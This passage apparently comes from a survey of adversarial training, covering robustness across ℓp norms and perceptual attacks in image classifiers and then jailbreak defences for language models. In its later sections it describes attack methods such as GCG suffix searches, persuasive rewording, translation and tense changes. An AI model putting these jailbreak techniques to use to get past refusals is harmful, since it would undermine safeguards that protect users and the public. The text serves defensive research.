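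The loss in ordinary accuracy has shrunk over time. Robust ImageNet models averaged 62.6% ordinary accuracy in 2019 and 77.4% in 2024. On CIFAR-10, the vision transformer that Wu and colleagues trained on generated pictures in 2025 has 95.8% ordinary accuracy, 3.7 points below the best ordinary model in Bunzel's comparison.

Researchers still treat the trade-off as unsolved, and *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) calls it hard to handle. *Robust Alignment* (2026) reports a better balance on CIFAR-100 than nine recent methods, measured by the mean of ordinary accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack. This mean can obscure large differences in robustness. An ordinary network with 73% accuracy and no robustness would score 36.5. In Addepalli and colleagues' tests, a robust network of the same design had 58.9% ordinary accuracy and 25.2% under AutoAttack, which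 gives a score of about 42.

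## The distance measure and attacks outside the trained set

An AutoAttack score at 8/255 measures accuracy only against attacks that change no pixel value by more than 8/255. A real attacker has no reason to respect that limit. On CIFAR-10, convolutional networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks usually have less than 11% accuracy against ℓ1 attacks of the standard size, because the ℓ1 ball contains changes that did not occur in training.

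### What each norm allows

The usual ℓ1 radius on CIFAR-10 is 12. This table measures three changes to a picture with 3,072 values in each norm:

| Change | ℓ∞ size | ℓ2 size | ℓ1 size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every value by 8/255 | 0.031 | 1.74 | 96.4 |
| One value by 128/255 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Twelve values by 1 | 1 | 3.46 | 12 |
| Usual radius | 0.031 | 0.50 | 12 |

The first change, a corner of the ℓ∞ ball, is eight times too large for the ℓ1 ball. The third, which turns twelve values from black to white, fits only in the ℓ1 ball. None of the three balls contains another.

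A linear classifier shows why robustness in one norm can come at the expense of another. An attacker with radius ε in the ℓp norm can shift its score by at most

$$\max_{\|v\|_p \le \varepsilon} |w \cdot v| = \varepsilon\,\|w\|_q, \qquad \frac{1}{p}+\frac{1}{q}=1$$

The shift therefore depends on the sum of the absolute weights for an ℓ∞ attacker, on their ℓ2 length for an ℓ2 attacker, and on the largest weight for an ℓ1 attacker. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training*, use the same formula as an approximation for neural networks, with a gradient in place of the weights. Consider two classifiers whose weights have the same ℓ2 length:

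| Weights | ℓ∞ shift, radius 8/255 | ℓ2 shift, radius 0.5 | ℓ1 shift, radius 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 on all 3,072 values | 96.4 | 27.7 | 12 |
| 16 on 12 values, 0 on the rest | 6.0 | 27.7 | 192 |

Training against ℓ∞ attacks favours the second classifier, which relies heavily on a few values. An ℓ1 attacker can concentrate the whole change on those values.

### Training in one norm and attacking in another

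Croce and Hein (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single ℓp-Threat Models*, trained a separate ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 against each norm, then attacked each network in all three norms at the radii above. Union accuracy is the share of images that a network classifies correctly under every attack in all three norms.

| Training | Ordinary accuracy | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
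| ℓ∞ | 84.0% | 48.1% | 59.7% | 6.3% | 6.3% |
| ℓ2 | 88.9% | 27.3% | 68.7% | 25.3% | 20.9% |
| ℓ1 | 85.9% | 22.1% | 64.9% | 59.5% | 22.1% |

Robustness carries over well to ℓ2 attacks. A network trained only on ℓ1 attacks comes within four points of the ℓ2-trained network against ℓ2 attacks. Much less robustness carries over between ℓ∞ and ℓ1, especially from ℓ∞ to ℓ1.

Better ℓ∞ training does not fix this weakness to attacks in other norms. Croce and Hein also tested five ℓ∞-trained CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, whose accuracy was 50.9% to 65.6% under ℓ∞ attacks but 5.0% to 10.8% under ℓ1 attacks. The network with the highest ℓ∞ accuracy had an ℓ1 accuracy of 8.1%. On ImageNet, two ℓ∞-trained ResNet-50 networks had 0.0% accuracy at an ℓ1 radius of 255. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports that for ten RobustBench models, worst-case accuracy across several norms averaged 23.5 percentage points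 below ℓ∞ accuracy.

Architecture can change how much robustness carries over to other norms. Yan and colleagues trained several CIFAR-10 networks against ℓ∞ attacks. A ResNet-18 had 45.8% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks and 8.1% under ℓ1 attacks, while a vision transformer had 31.0% and 32.6%. The transformer was much weaker against ℓ∞ attacks, but its union accuracy was 28.1%, compared with 8.1% for the ResNet. One entry in their results for this transformer is impossible, since the final checkpoint's union accuracy is higher than its ℓ∞ accuracy. But a larger transformer shows the same pattern, so the difference between architectures is probably real. The difference was much smaller on ImageNet, where two ℓ∞-trained transformers in Croce and Hein's tests had only about 3% accuracy under ℓ1 attacks.

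In *Robustifying ℓ∞ Adversarial Training to the Union of Perturbation Models*, Patil, Tuttle and colleagues (2021) offer a reason why any robustness carries over to other norms. They compared the directions of ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks on CIFAR-10 images. Against an ordinary network, the ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks spread over almost all of about 3,000 directions. When the network was trained with TRADES in an ℓ∞ ball, attacks in all three norms lay mostly within the same 250 directions. They attribute this to adversarial training flattening the decision boundary, so that the quickest way across it is similar whichever norm the attacker uses.

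They used this finding to improve ℓ∞ training by adding random noise to the inputs, with more noise in the directions where attacks tend to be large. At test time, the method averages the network's outputs over noisy copies of the input. Union accuracy rose by 14 to 20 points, and training took about 10% longer. Random noise alone did little against ℓ∞ attacks, but combining it with worst-case training extended the benefit of that training to other norms.

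Training in a new norm can also reduce the robustness a network already has. Croce and Hein took the network with 65.6% ℓ∞ accuracy and trained it on ℓ1 attacks for three more passes through the data. Its ℓ1 accuracy rose from 8.1% to 70.2%, while its ℓ∞ accuracy fell to 33.9%. Three passes of ℓ∞ training on an ℓ2-trained network raised ℓ∞ accuracy from 43.1% to 58.5% and lowered ℓ1 accuracy from 34.6% to 11.4%. An ordinary network has almost no robustness in any of these norms, so this loss appears only in networks that are already robust.

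### Data that force a choice

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, prove that for some data no classifier can resist both ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks. They use Tsipras and colleagues' example, with its one strong feature of ±1 and many noisy weak ones that average ±η. The ℓ∞ attacker has a radius of 2η and the ℓ1 attacker a radius of 2. One way to see the result is as follows:

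1. Take inputs from class +1. The ℓ∞ attacker shifts every weak feature by 2η, so the weak features now look like those of class −1. The strong feature stays as it was.
2. Take inputs from class −1. The ℓ1 attacker spends the whole budget on reversing the strong feature, which now looks like that of class +1. The weak features stay as they were.
3. The two groups of altered inputs now have exactly the same distribution but opposite true labels. If a classifier is right on 80% of one group, it is wrong on 80% of the other.
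4. The same holds with the classes swapped, so accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks and accuracy under ℓ1 attacks add up to at most 100%.

The average of the two accuracies is therefore at most 50%, no better than a classifier that always gives the same answer. Tramèr and Boneh prove a similar but slightly weaker result for ℓ∞ changes combined with small rotations and shifts. For real pictures, Sun and colleagues link this second conflict to which pixels networks rely on. PGD-trained networks were sensitive mainly to a few pixels that outline an object, while networks trained on rotations and shifts were sensitive to pixels across the picture.

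### Training on several sets at once

The choice is less stark with real pictures, where training on several balls together gives much higher union accuracy than training on any one of them. Tramèr and Boneh propose two strategies, both of which run a separate search in each ball around every training picture. The maximum strategy trains only on the result with the highest loss, which is worst-case augmentation for the union of the balls. The average strategy trains on all the results equally. With three norms, either strategy takes about three times as long as standard adversarial training.

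Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards A Unified Min-Max Framework for Adversarial Exploration and Robustness*, connect the two strategies by giving each of K attacks a weight. The weights are non-negative, add up to 1, and maximise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{K} w_i L_i - \frac{\gamma}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left(w_i - \frac{1}{K}\right)^2$$

where L_i is the loss under attack i. A very large γ keeps the weights equal, as in the average strategy, and a γ near zero puts all the weight on the worst attack. For two attacks with losses of 1 and 2 and γ = 2, the weights are 0.25 and 0.75.

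On CIFAR-10, Tramèr and Boneh used radii of 4/255 in ℓ∞ and about 7.8 in ℓ1. A network trained and attacked in ℓ∞ had 71.0% accuracy, and one trained and attacked in ℓ1 had 66.2%. A single network that matched both figures could have a union accuracy of at most 66.2%, if its failures under the two attacks overlapped as much as possible. Training on both attacks reached 61.1% with the maximum strategy and 59.4% with the average strategy. Both of these networks had 100% accuracy on the training data and fell short only on new pictures, so capacity wasn't the obstacle.

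On MNIST, the inner search failed to find strong ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks. Most MNIST pixels are black, and the ℓ∞-trained network learned filters that ignore any pixel value below the attack radius of 0.3. An ℓ1 or ℓ2 attacker can push a pixel past that threshold, but the gradient is zero below it, so a gradient search can't detect that a larger change would work. Networks trained on all three norms learned the same filters. They appeared robust to ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks until Tramèr and Boneh tried attacks that don't use gradients, which reduced the union accuracy to only about 50%.

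### Choosing the norm at each step

*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* combines the searches instead of running them separately. Its method, multi steepest descent (MSD), works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current perturbed picture.
2. Take one trial step for each norm. The ℓ∞ step moves every value by the same amount, the ℓ2 step follows the gradient, and the ℓ1 step changes only the values with the largest gradients.
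3. Bring each trial result back into its own ball.
4. Keep the result with the highest loss and repeat.

The search can therefore switch between norms. All three trial steps use the same gradient, so MSD takes only about twice as long as training on one norm. On MNIST, the paper reports a union accuracy of 58.4% for MSD, compared with 42.1% for the maximum strategy and 34.9% for the average strategy. On CIFAR-10, the figures are 47.0% for MSD, 34.9% for the maximum strategy and 40.6% for the average strategy.

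MSD's CIFAR-10 advantage over the maximum strategy disappeared when Croce and Hein retrained the methods and tested them with stronger attacks. MSD reached 43.9% and the maximum strategy 44.0%. The earlier result may therefore be due more to how the two methods were tuned than to MSD's combined search.

### Leaving out the middle norm

Croce and Hein's method, E-AT, trains only on ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks and relies on a geometric argument to cover ℓ2. If a linear classifier gives two points the same label, it gives that label to every point on the line segment between them. A linear classifier that is robust in the ℓ∞ and ℓ1 balls is therefore also robust on every line segment that joins a point in one ball to a point in the other.

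Without the mixtures, the smallest perturbation outside both balls has an ℓ2 norm of only 0.22. It changes one value by 8/255 and all the others by about 1/255. Including the mixtures raises this minimum to about 0.6, above the usual ℓ2 radius of 0.5.

Neural networks aren't linear, so Croce and Hein tested the prediction on them. They trained networks with different pairs of radii, chosen so that the mixtures would give the same ℓ2 robustness for every pair, while the balls alone would guarantee between 0.13 and 0.44. The networks had similar ℓ2 robustness, which matches the prediction based on mixtures.

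For each batch of pictures, E-AT uses one of the two norms and chooses it more often if its recent error rate is higher. With error rates of 60% under ℓ1 and 40% under ℓ∞, it would use ℓ1 for 60% of batches. Croce and Hein compared the methods on the ResNet-18 from the earlier table. The times come from additional training of an already robust network:

| Training | Ordinary accuracy | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Union | Time per pass |
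|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 84.0% | 48.1% | 59.7% | 6.3% | 6.3% | 151 s |
| Average | 84.6% | 40.8% | 68.4% | 52.1% | 40.1% | 479 s |
| Maximum | 80.4% | 45.7% | 66.0% | 48.6% | 44.0% | 466 s |
| MSD | 81.1% | 44.9% | 65.9% | 49.5% | 43.9% | 306 s |
| E-AT | 81.9% | 43.0% | 66.4% | 53.0% | 42.4% | 160 s |

The maximum strategy raises union accuracy by almost 38 points while lowering ℓ∞ accuracy by only 2.4 points and ordinary accuracy by only 3.6 points. But its accuracy under ℓ1 attacks is 11 points lower than the ℓ1-trained network's.

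E-AT's shortcut works only when the ℓ2 radius is small enough. Jiang and Singh (2024) repeated the comparison in *RAMP* with an ℓ2 radius of 1.5, far above the 0.6 that the mixtures cover. E-AT's union accuracy was then 25.5%, compared with 35.6% for the maximum strategy.

### Adapting large networks

A network that is already robust in one norm can be made robust in others without retraining from scratch. Croce and Hein trained existing networks with E-AT for three passes on CIFAR-10 and one pass on ImageNet. Jiang and Singh's method, RAMP, starts from the same kind of network but adds a penalty to the maximum strategy. When the network classifies a picture correctly under an ℓ∞ attack, the penalty pulls its output under an ℓ1 attack towards the same answer. RAMP can also mix in the parts of an ordinary training update that point in a similar direction to the adversarial update.

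| Network | Ordinary accuracy | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞-trained | 90.7% | 65.6% | 66.9% | 8.1% | 8.1% |
| The same after E-AT | 89.6% | 54.4% | 76.7% | 58.0% | 51.6% |
| The same after RAMP | 90.6% | 54.7% | 74.6% | 57.9% | 53.3% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞-trained | 72.8% | 41.7% | 45.3% | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| The same after E-AT | 68.4% | 38.1% | 51.8% | 23.8% | 23.4% |
| The same after RAMP | 66.0% | 35.7% | 50.2% | 30.0% | 29.1% |

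The rows for the starting networks come from Croce and Hein, and the others come from Jiang and Singh. On CIFAR-10, the network loses about 11 points of ℓ∞ accuracy and gains about 50 points of ℓ1 accuracy. RAMP's advantage on ImageNet may be smaller than it looks, because Croce and Hein measured a union accuracy of 26.7% for their E-AT version of this network, not 23.4%. For a ResNet-18 trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, RAMP reached 44.6% and the maximum strategy reached 44.0%, a difference within the variation between runs.

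RAMP's 53.3% is more than 20 points below the best ℓ∞ accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the same radius, but RAMP started from a network published in 2020. Newer methods have brought modest gains. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) chooses among several specialised sub-networks for each picture and reports a union accuracy of 18.2% on CIFAR-100, against 15.2% for MSD, and 39.7% against 35.8% on a 100-class version of ImageNet. *S2O* (2026) adds a penalty based on weight statistics to Jiang and Singh's method and reports state-of-the-art union accuracy on CIFAR-10 at two sets of radii.

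During joint training, robustness in one norm can also fall sharply without a similar drop in the others. Yan and colleagues trained a large CIFAR-10 network on ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks with Muon, a newer method for computing weight updates. Between the best checkpoint and the last, ℓ∞ accuracy fell only from 40.0% to 37.9% and ordinary accuracy rose by ten points, but ℓ1 accuracy fell from 47.7% to 11.1%. They chose the best checkpoint by ℓ∞ accuracy, which would have given little warning of the ℓ1 drop.

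### Perceptual distances and unforeseen attacks

Adding more norms still leaves out most ways to alter a picture. Croce and Hein tested CIFAR-10 networks against eight attacks not used in training. One changes a few pixels, one a patch, and one a frame around the picture. The other five, which Kang and colleagues designed in 2019, search for damaging fog, snow, patterned noise, elastic warping or JPEG distortion. Croce and Hein also measured average accuracy under common corruptions, which are random rather than searched for.

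One of the networks was trained with perceptual adversarial training (PAT), which Laidlaw and colleagues introduced in 2021. PAT replaces the norm ball with the set of images within a given LPIPS distance of the original. LPIPS is the measure of visual difference that Addepalli and colleagues used. Laidlaw and colleagues hoped that training on this set would also protect against attacks not specified in advance.

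| Training | Common corruptions | Fog | Elastic warping | Patches | Average of eight attacks | All eight attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 71.6% | 47.3% | 0.2% | 8.1% | 12.2% | 0.0% |
| ℓ∞ | 72.6% | 36.0% | 59.4% | 21.6% | 30.5% | 2.0% |
| ℓ2 | 79.2% | 44.9% | 56.6% | 25.0% | 29.6% | 4.5% |
| ℓ1 | 75.0% | 35.6% | 53.3% | 41.3% | 34.9% | 8.6% |
| PAT | 76.9% | 53.5% | 53.5% | 37.9% | 33.9% | 8.0% |
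| Maximum | 71.3% | 34.5% | 58.5% | 34.6% | 39.7% | 15.3% |
| E-AT | 71.3% | 34.8% | 58.6% | 37.7% | 40.4% | 15.9% |

The last column counts only pictures that the network classifies correctly under all eight attacks. Training in a norm ball helps greatly against elastic warping, even though warping can move pixel values far outside the ball, but it makes networks worse against fog. PAT is the only adversarial training method in the table that improves on ordinary training against fog, and it also does well on common corruptions. But a network trained on several norms classifies about twice as many pictures correctly under all eight attacks as the PAT network does. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the PAT network has a different architecture from the others.

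High accuracy on common corruptions is poor evidence of robustness to attacks that search for worst-case perturbations. In Jiang and Singh's tests, a network produced by a method designed for common corruptions had 91.1% accuracy on them but 0.0% against a set of six unforeseen attacks. RAMP had 75.5% accuracy on the corruptions and 26.1% against the attacks, and the maximum strategy had 71.0% and 24.4%.

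The starting network and the loss also affect how robustness carries over. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) trained 40 pretrained networks on six small datasets with ℓ∞ attacks of radius 4/255, then tested them on ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks and common corruptions. Across 1,440 training configurations, TRADES did better overall than standard adversarial training. Convolutional networks with ordinary supervised pretraining on large datasets were often the best choice, but pretraining on adversarial examples was clearly better when little computation was available for the later training. Yan and colleagues' transformers did better than convolutional networks under ℓ1 attacks, which seems to conflict with this preference for convolutional networks, but those transformers were trained on CIFAR-10 and did well only compared with convolutional networks that failed badly.

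Training on unusual attacks can reduce robustness to ordinary ones. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, started with an ℓ∞-trained CIFAR-10 network and trained it for three passes on one type of attack after another. Training on norm-ball attacks improved robustness to most of the other types, such as blur and snow, but training on most of those other types reduced robustness to norm-ball attacks. The gains and losses summed to slightly less than zero. Because the training was sequential, each effect may depend partly on which attacks came before.

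They propose switching attacks frequently and choosing each one by its recent benefit. The method tracks how quickly the loss under each attack is falling and whether training on that attack has raised or lowered the losses under the others. It still occasionally tries attacks it has rarely used, in case their benefit has changed.

An attacker can also combine changes that a network has met separately. Tramèr and Boneh tested networks trained with the maximum strategy against attacks that share one budget between two kinds of change, such as half the allowed rotation with half the allowed ℓ∞ radius:

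| Dataset and trained sets | One kind of change per picture | Mixed changes |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ and ℓ1 | 61.1% | 58.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ and rotations with shifts | 65.7% | 56.0% |
| MNIST, ℓ∞ and rotations with shifts | 83.8% | 62.6% |

Mixing two norms makes an attack only slightly stronger, as expected from the argument about linear classifiers, but mixing pixel changes with rotations and shifts does much more damage. The MNIST network loses 21 points of accuracy to an attacker who uses only the kinds of change it was trained on, each at less than full strength.

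## Text and language models

Before asking whether worst-case training makes a language model robust, we have to decide which changes of wording count as perturbations. For images, a radius or a range of angles is enough to define the perturbation set, but no such simple measure tracks the meaning of a text. Changing "best" to "worst" in a film review alters one word and reverses the verdict, while a good paraphrase can change nearly every word and keep the verdict the same. Text is also discrete, so a word can't be changed by an arbitrarily small amount.

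### Three perturbation sets

One kind of perturbation set lets an attacker replace each word with any word from a fixed list of near-synonyms. Another allows small changes to embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent tokens (words or parts of words). A third contains every possible wording of a request to a chatbot for the same forbidden content.

| Perturbation set | Can a search find the worst case? | Is membership well defined? |
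|---|---|---|
| Word substitutions from a fixed list | By listing for short texts, only approximately for long ones | Yes, though some substitutions may change the meaning |
| Small changes to embeddings | Approximately, by gradient ascent | Yes, though most members match no real text |
| Prompts for the same forbidden content | No, a search can only sample them | No, someone must judge whether two prompts ask for the same thing |

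Even a few possible substitutions per word produce a huge number of versions of a text. A sentence of 20 words with five options for each word has 5²⁰ versions, or about 95 trillion, and checking them all at a million per second would take three years. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, counted a median of 10³¹ versions per film review in IMDB, a standard dataset.

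These sets are still small when measured by the logarithm of their size, which is the measure that matters in the theory of how robustness carries over to new inputs. The logarithm is about 32 for the 20-word sentence and 71 for the median review, compared with 8,700 for the usual ℓ∞ ball around a CIFAR-10 picture. The theory therefore suggests that, with word substitutions, finding the worst case is harder than getting robustness to carry over to new inputs.

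### Certified word substitutions

Jia and colleagues avoided the search by using interval bound propagation, as in certified training on images. For each word, they took the smallest box that contains the embeddings of its permitted substitutes. If three substitutes have the embeddings (1, 3), (2, 5) and (0, 4), the box runs from 0 to 2 in the first value and from 3 to 5 in the second. The box also contains points, such as (0, 5), that match no word, so the bound can overstate the worst case. To tighten the bound, they trained an extra layer that rearranges the embeddings to fill their boxes better.

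They compared this method with random augmentation, which added four randomly altered copies of each training text. On IMDB, the task was to classify a review as positive or negative. On SNLI, it was to determine whether the second of two sentences follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither, and the attacker could change only the second sentence. The attack was a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and combines the most damaging texts found so far.

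| Training | IMDB, under attack | IMDB, certified | SNLI, under attack | SNLI, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% | 40.5% | 2.3% |
| Random augmentation | 35.2% | 0.3% | 68.5% | 7.7% |
| Certified training | 75.0% | 74.2% | 75.0% | 72.7% |

Random augmentation achieved most of the available gain under attack on SNLI but less than half of it on IMDB, where texts can be hundreds of words long. Rotations and norm balls differ in a similar way, because random draws help most when the set of possible perturbations is small. But the attack gives only an upper estimate of the augmented models' robustness, and their certificates are too loose to show how robust they are.

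Certified training lowered ordinary accuracy from 89% to 81% on IMDB and from 83% to 79% on SNLI. The robust IMDB model classified only 86% of the unaltered training reviews correctly, and making it wider or deeper did not help. Jia and colleagues suggest that better optimisation or tighter bounds might help.

They also found that near-synonyms form long chains. If a model had to treat every word exactly like its neighbours on the list, 19,122 words of a 50,000-word vocabulary would become interchangeable, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". Overlapping norm balls cause the same problem. Robustness within each set doesn't require identical treatment, because the attacker is allowed only one step along the chain.

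*Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (Huang, Stanforth and colleagues, 2019) applied the same kind of bound to single-character changes as well as synonyms. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that these bounds become too loose to use on BERT, a much deeper language model, and certifies 76.45% accuracy on IMDB with a different method. All these certificates cover only the listed substitutions, so they don't guarantee robustness against an attacker who inserts a sentence.

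### Trigger phrases and typing errors

Inserted text can greatly reduce a classifier's accuracy. Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, searched for three-word phrases, called triggers, that make a sentiment classifier misclassify as many reviews as possible when added to the start of each review. They then trained the classifier on reviews with these triggers added, searched for new triggers, and repeated the cycle 100 times. Accuracy on reviews with a newly found trigger rose from 3% to 49%, while accuracy on reviews without triggers rose from 82% to 84%.

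This is weak evidence of robustness. The attacker must use one phrase for all reviews, which is easier to resist than a separate phrase for each, and the search may miss more damaging phrases. The test also used only negative reviews, with triggers meant to make the classifier label them positive. A classifier that had become more inclined to answer "negative" would therefore score better both with and without triggers.

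In *Small Data, Big Noise*, Cohen, Simai and Shaham (2026) used worst-case augmentation to adapt language models with little training data. Their basic method takes one gradient step in an ℓ∞ ball around the embeddings. They found that most whole-word changes stay near the original embedding, but many typos do not. A missing letter can make the model split a word into different tokens, which moves the embeddings far outside the ball. They therefore added a second search over all single-character edits, using the gradient to choose the most damaging one.

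| Training on 1,000 word pairs | No errors | Deleted letter | Swapped letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.8% | 60.7% | 56.8% |
| Embedding changes | 89.8% | 60.8% | 57.2% |
| Embedding changes and character edits | 89.6% | 65.1% | 62.8% |

Training on embedding changes alone made almost no difference to accuracy on these errors. For tasks where the model writes an answer, Cohen, Simai and Shaham used a form of worst-of-k. They asked another language model for several variants of each training text and trained on the variant with the highest loss. With 200 training examples, this raised the score on questions about tweets from 68.1 to 80.8 on clean text and from 51.6 to 65.6 on text with deleted letters.

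The gains depended heavily on how the model was adapted. On a small dataset of banking questions, embedding-based training raised accuracy by an average of 19.6 points when it updated only a small set of added parameters, but by 0.9 points when it updated the whole model. The tests used random errors, not attacks, so these are gains in ordinary accuracy and tolerance of noise.

### Training a chatbot on searched prompts

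Chatbots raise a different problem because there is no single correct label to preserve. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce content its developers trained it to refuse. The model should refuse harmful requests however they are worded, but still answer harmless requests that look similar. Training on jailbreaks can therefore fail if the model still answers some harmful requests or starts refusing harmless ones.

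Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, introduced a training method called R2D2. It uses greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), an attack that searches for a string of tokens to append to a harmful request. A full search took 20 minutes for one prompt on a model with 7 billion parameters, far too long to repeat at every training step. R2D2 instead keeps a pool of 180 prompts and works as follows:

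1. Draw eight prompts from the pool and improve each with five steps of GCG against the current model.
2. Update the model to make the harmful answers less likely and a fixed refusal more likely, while also training it on ordinary conversations.
3. Return the improved prompts to the pool and repeat, replacing a fifth of the pool every 50 updates.

After 500 updates, GCG succeeded on 5.9% of harmful requests against the model trained with R2D2, compared with 31.8% against Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the most robust open models at the time. R2D2 helped less against attacks unlike GCG, such as those in which another language model keeps rewording the request. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that training may need to include several kinds of attack.

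The R2D2 model lost only a little general ability, scoring 6.0 out of 10 on a test where a similar model scored 6.5. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, found a larger loss when they wrote 40 harmless requests in the same grammatical style as the harmful training prompts. R2D2 answered only 42.5% of them. It had partly learned to refuse that style, and it answered some harmful requests written in a different one.

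### Training on embedding changes

Xhonneux and colleagues replaced the search over tokens with ten gradient steps in an ℓ2 ball around each token's embedding. Generating one adversarial example then takes 20 passes through the model instead of 2,570. By their count, a full run of their main method, continuous adversarial training (CAT), takes about 700 times fewer passes than R2D2.

They tested the resulting models on real text, using 40 harmful requests. For Mistral 7B, CAT reduced the success rate of GCG from 87.5% to 17.5%, but an attack that rewords the request still succeeded 77.5% of the time, down from 90%. For a smaller model, Phi-3-Mini, the rewording attack succeeded on 40% of requests both before and after CAT, while the share of harmless requests answered fell from 97.5% to 65%. When Phi-3-Mini was trained with a variant that penalises departures from the original model, all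 three main attacks failed on all 40 requests, and the model still answered 90% of harmless requests. With only 40 requests, though, zero successes are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7%.

Repeating the training without perturbations gave almost no protection, so the inner search was essential. A one-step version of the search gave similar protection against GCG, so the search did not have to be very thorough.

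### Why robustness to embedding changes may carry over

The ball does not contain the embeddings of every text an attacker might use, so robustness inside it does not guarantee robustness to those texts. For the models with 7 billion parameters, Xhonneux and colleagues used radii of 5% to 7.5% of the average embedding's length. Two embeddings of average length that point in unrelated directions (at right angles) are 141% of that length apart, so replacing one token with the other moves the embedding about 19 to 28 times as far as the ball allows. An appended string also adds tokens that have no counterpart in the original prompt. Any protection against such attacks therefore depends on robustness extending beyond the ball.

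Some theoretical work supports this. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, study a simplified transformer, the type of network behind most language models. They prove an upper bound on its error under attacks on the original input, and the bound falls as the training radius in embedding space grows. A falling bound doesn't prove that the error falls, and real chatbots are much more complicated. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a related result from 2025, in which training on appended strings of one length protects against strings whose length grows with the square of the training length, so doubling the training length would quadruple the length covered.

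Xhonneux and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.99 (p = 0.0075) between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG. That p-value is consistent with a sample of only four models, all versions of the same one, so the correlation may not hold more widely.

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) covers adversarial training for models that rank search results or score a chatbot's answers. Neither embedding-based training nor training on token changes reliably protected these models against inserted content. Training on inserted content did, but it usually helped less against the other attacks. This is similar to training an image model on perturbations in one norm and then attacking it in another.

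### Rewording first, then searching nearby

*MixAT* (Dékány et al., 2025) combines rewording with embedding changes. In half of the training batches, it rewords the harmful request using one of 40 persuasion strategies, then searches the embedding ball around the new wording. In the other half, it searches the ball around the original request. Rewording moves the center of the ball, as random cropping does for images.

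The tests covered several versions of Zephyr 7B, using 40 harmful requests and 250 harmless ones. In the fourth column, a harmful request counts as a success for the attacker if any of seven approaches works, including simply asking.

| Training | GCG succeeds | Persuasive rewording succeeds | Any approach succeeds | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 85.0% | 87.5% | 100.0% | 98.8% |
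| R2D2 | 0.0% | 65.0% | 77.5% | 33.6% |
| CAT | 5.0% | 40.0% | 70.0% | 50.8% |
| Rewordings only | 55.0% | 2.5% | 77.5% | 94.0% |
| Rewordings and embedding changes, separately | 10.0% | 2.5% | 22.5% | 47.2% |
| MixAT | 12.5% | 0.0% | 15.0% | 74.0% |
| MixAT with some GCG strings | 2.5% | 0.0% | 7.5% | 56.4% |

R2D2 and training on rewordings each protect well against the kind of attack they train on, but leave the other kind largely effective. Combining rewordings with embedding changes works far better than using either alone. It matters less whether they are combined in one example or trained on separately. The difference in the fourth column is only three requests out of 40, though MixAT also answers many more harmless requests. The rewordings also had to be updated as the model changed, since preparing all the adversarial examples in advance raised the attack success rate on Llama 3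 8B from 25% to 52.5%.

The largest model that Dékány and colleagues trained was Qwen2.5-32B, with 32 billion parameters. MixAT reduced the success rate of the combined attacks from 100% to 7.5%, but the share of harmless requests the model answered also fell, from 98.8% to 47.2%. This loss did not show up in its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, which only fell from 81.1% to 80.7%.

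### Prompts that training did not cover

Even if training finds the worst-case perturbation of every training prompt, the model can remain vulnerable to ordinary rewordings. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, point out that adversarially trained models may refuse a carefully optimised attack but comply when someone translates the request or changes its tense. They attribute this to training data that cover too little of natural language. In such cases the third premise, that robustness carries over to new inputs, fails.

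Their method uses a diffusion language model, which can work backwards from a harmful answer to prompts that might lead to it. They generated 1,000 prompts for each type of harmful request, kept the 16 most effective, and trained on changes to the embeddings of those prompts. They report substantially better robustness than earlier methods on models with 8 and 14 billion parameters.

They also prove a bound on how much the average worst-case loss can differ between generated and natural prompts. If the worst-case loss never exceeds M and the total variation distance between the two prompt distributions (which ranges from 0 to 1) is at most ε, the averages differ by at most 2Mε, or 0.3 for M = 3 and ε = 0.05. Nobody has measured ε for real prompts, and keeping only the most effective generated prompts changes the distribution assumed in the theorem.

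### Attackers who adapt to the defence

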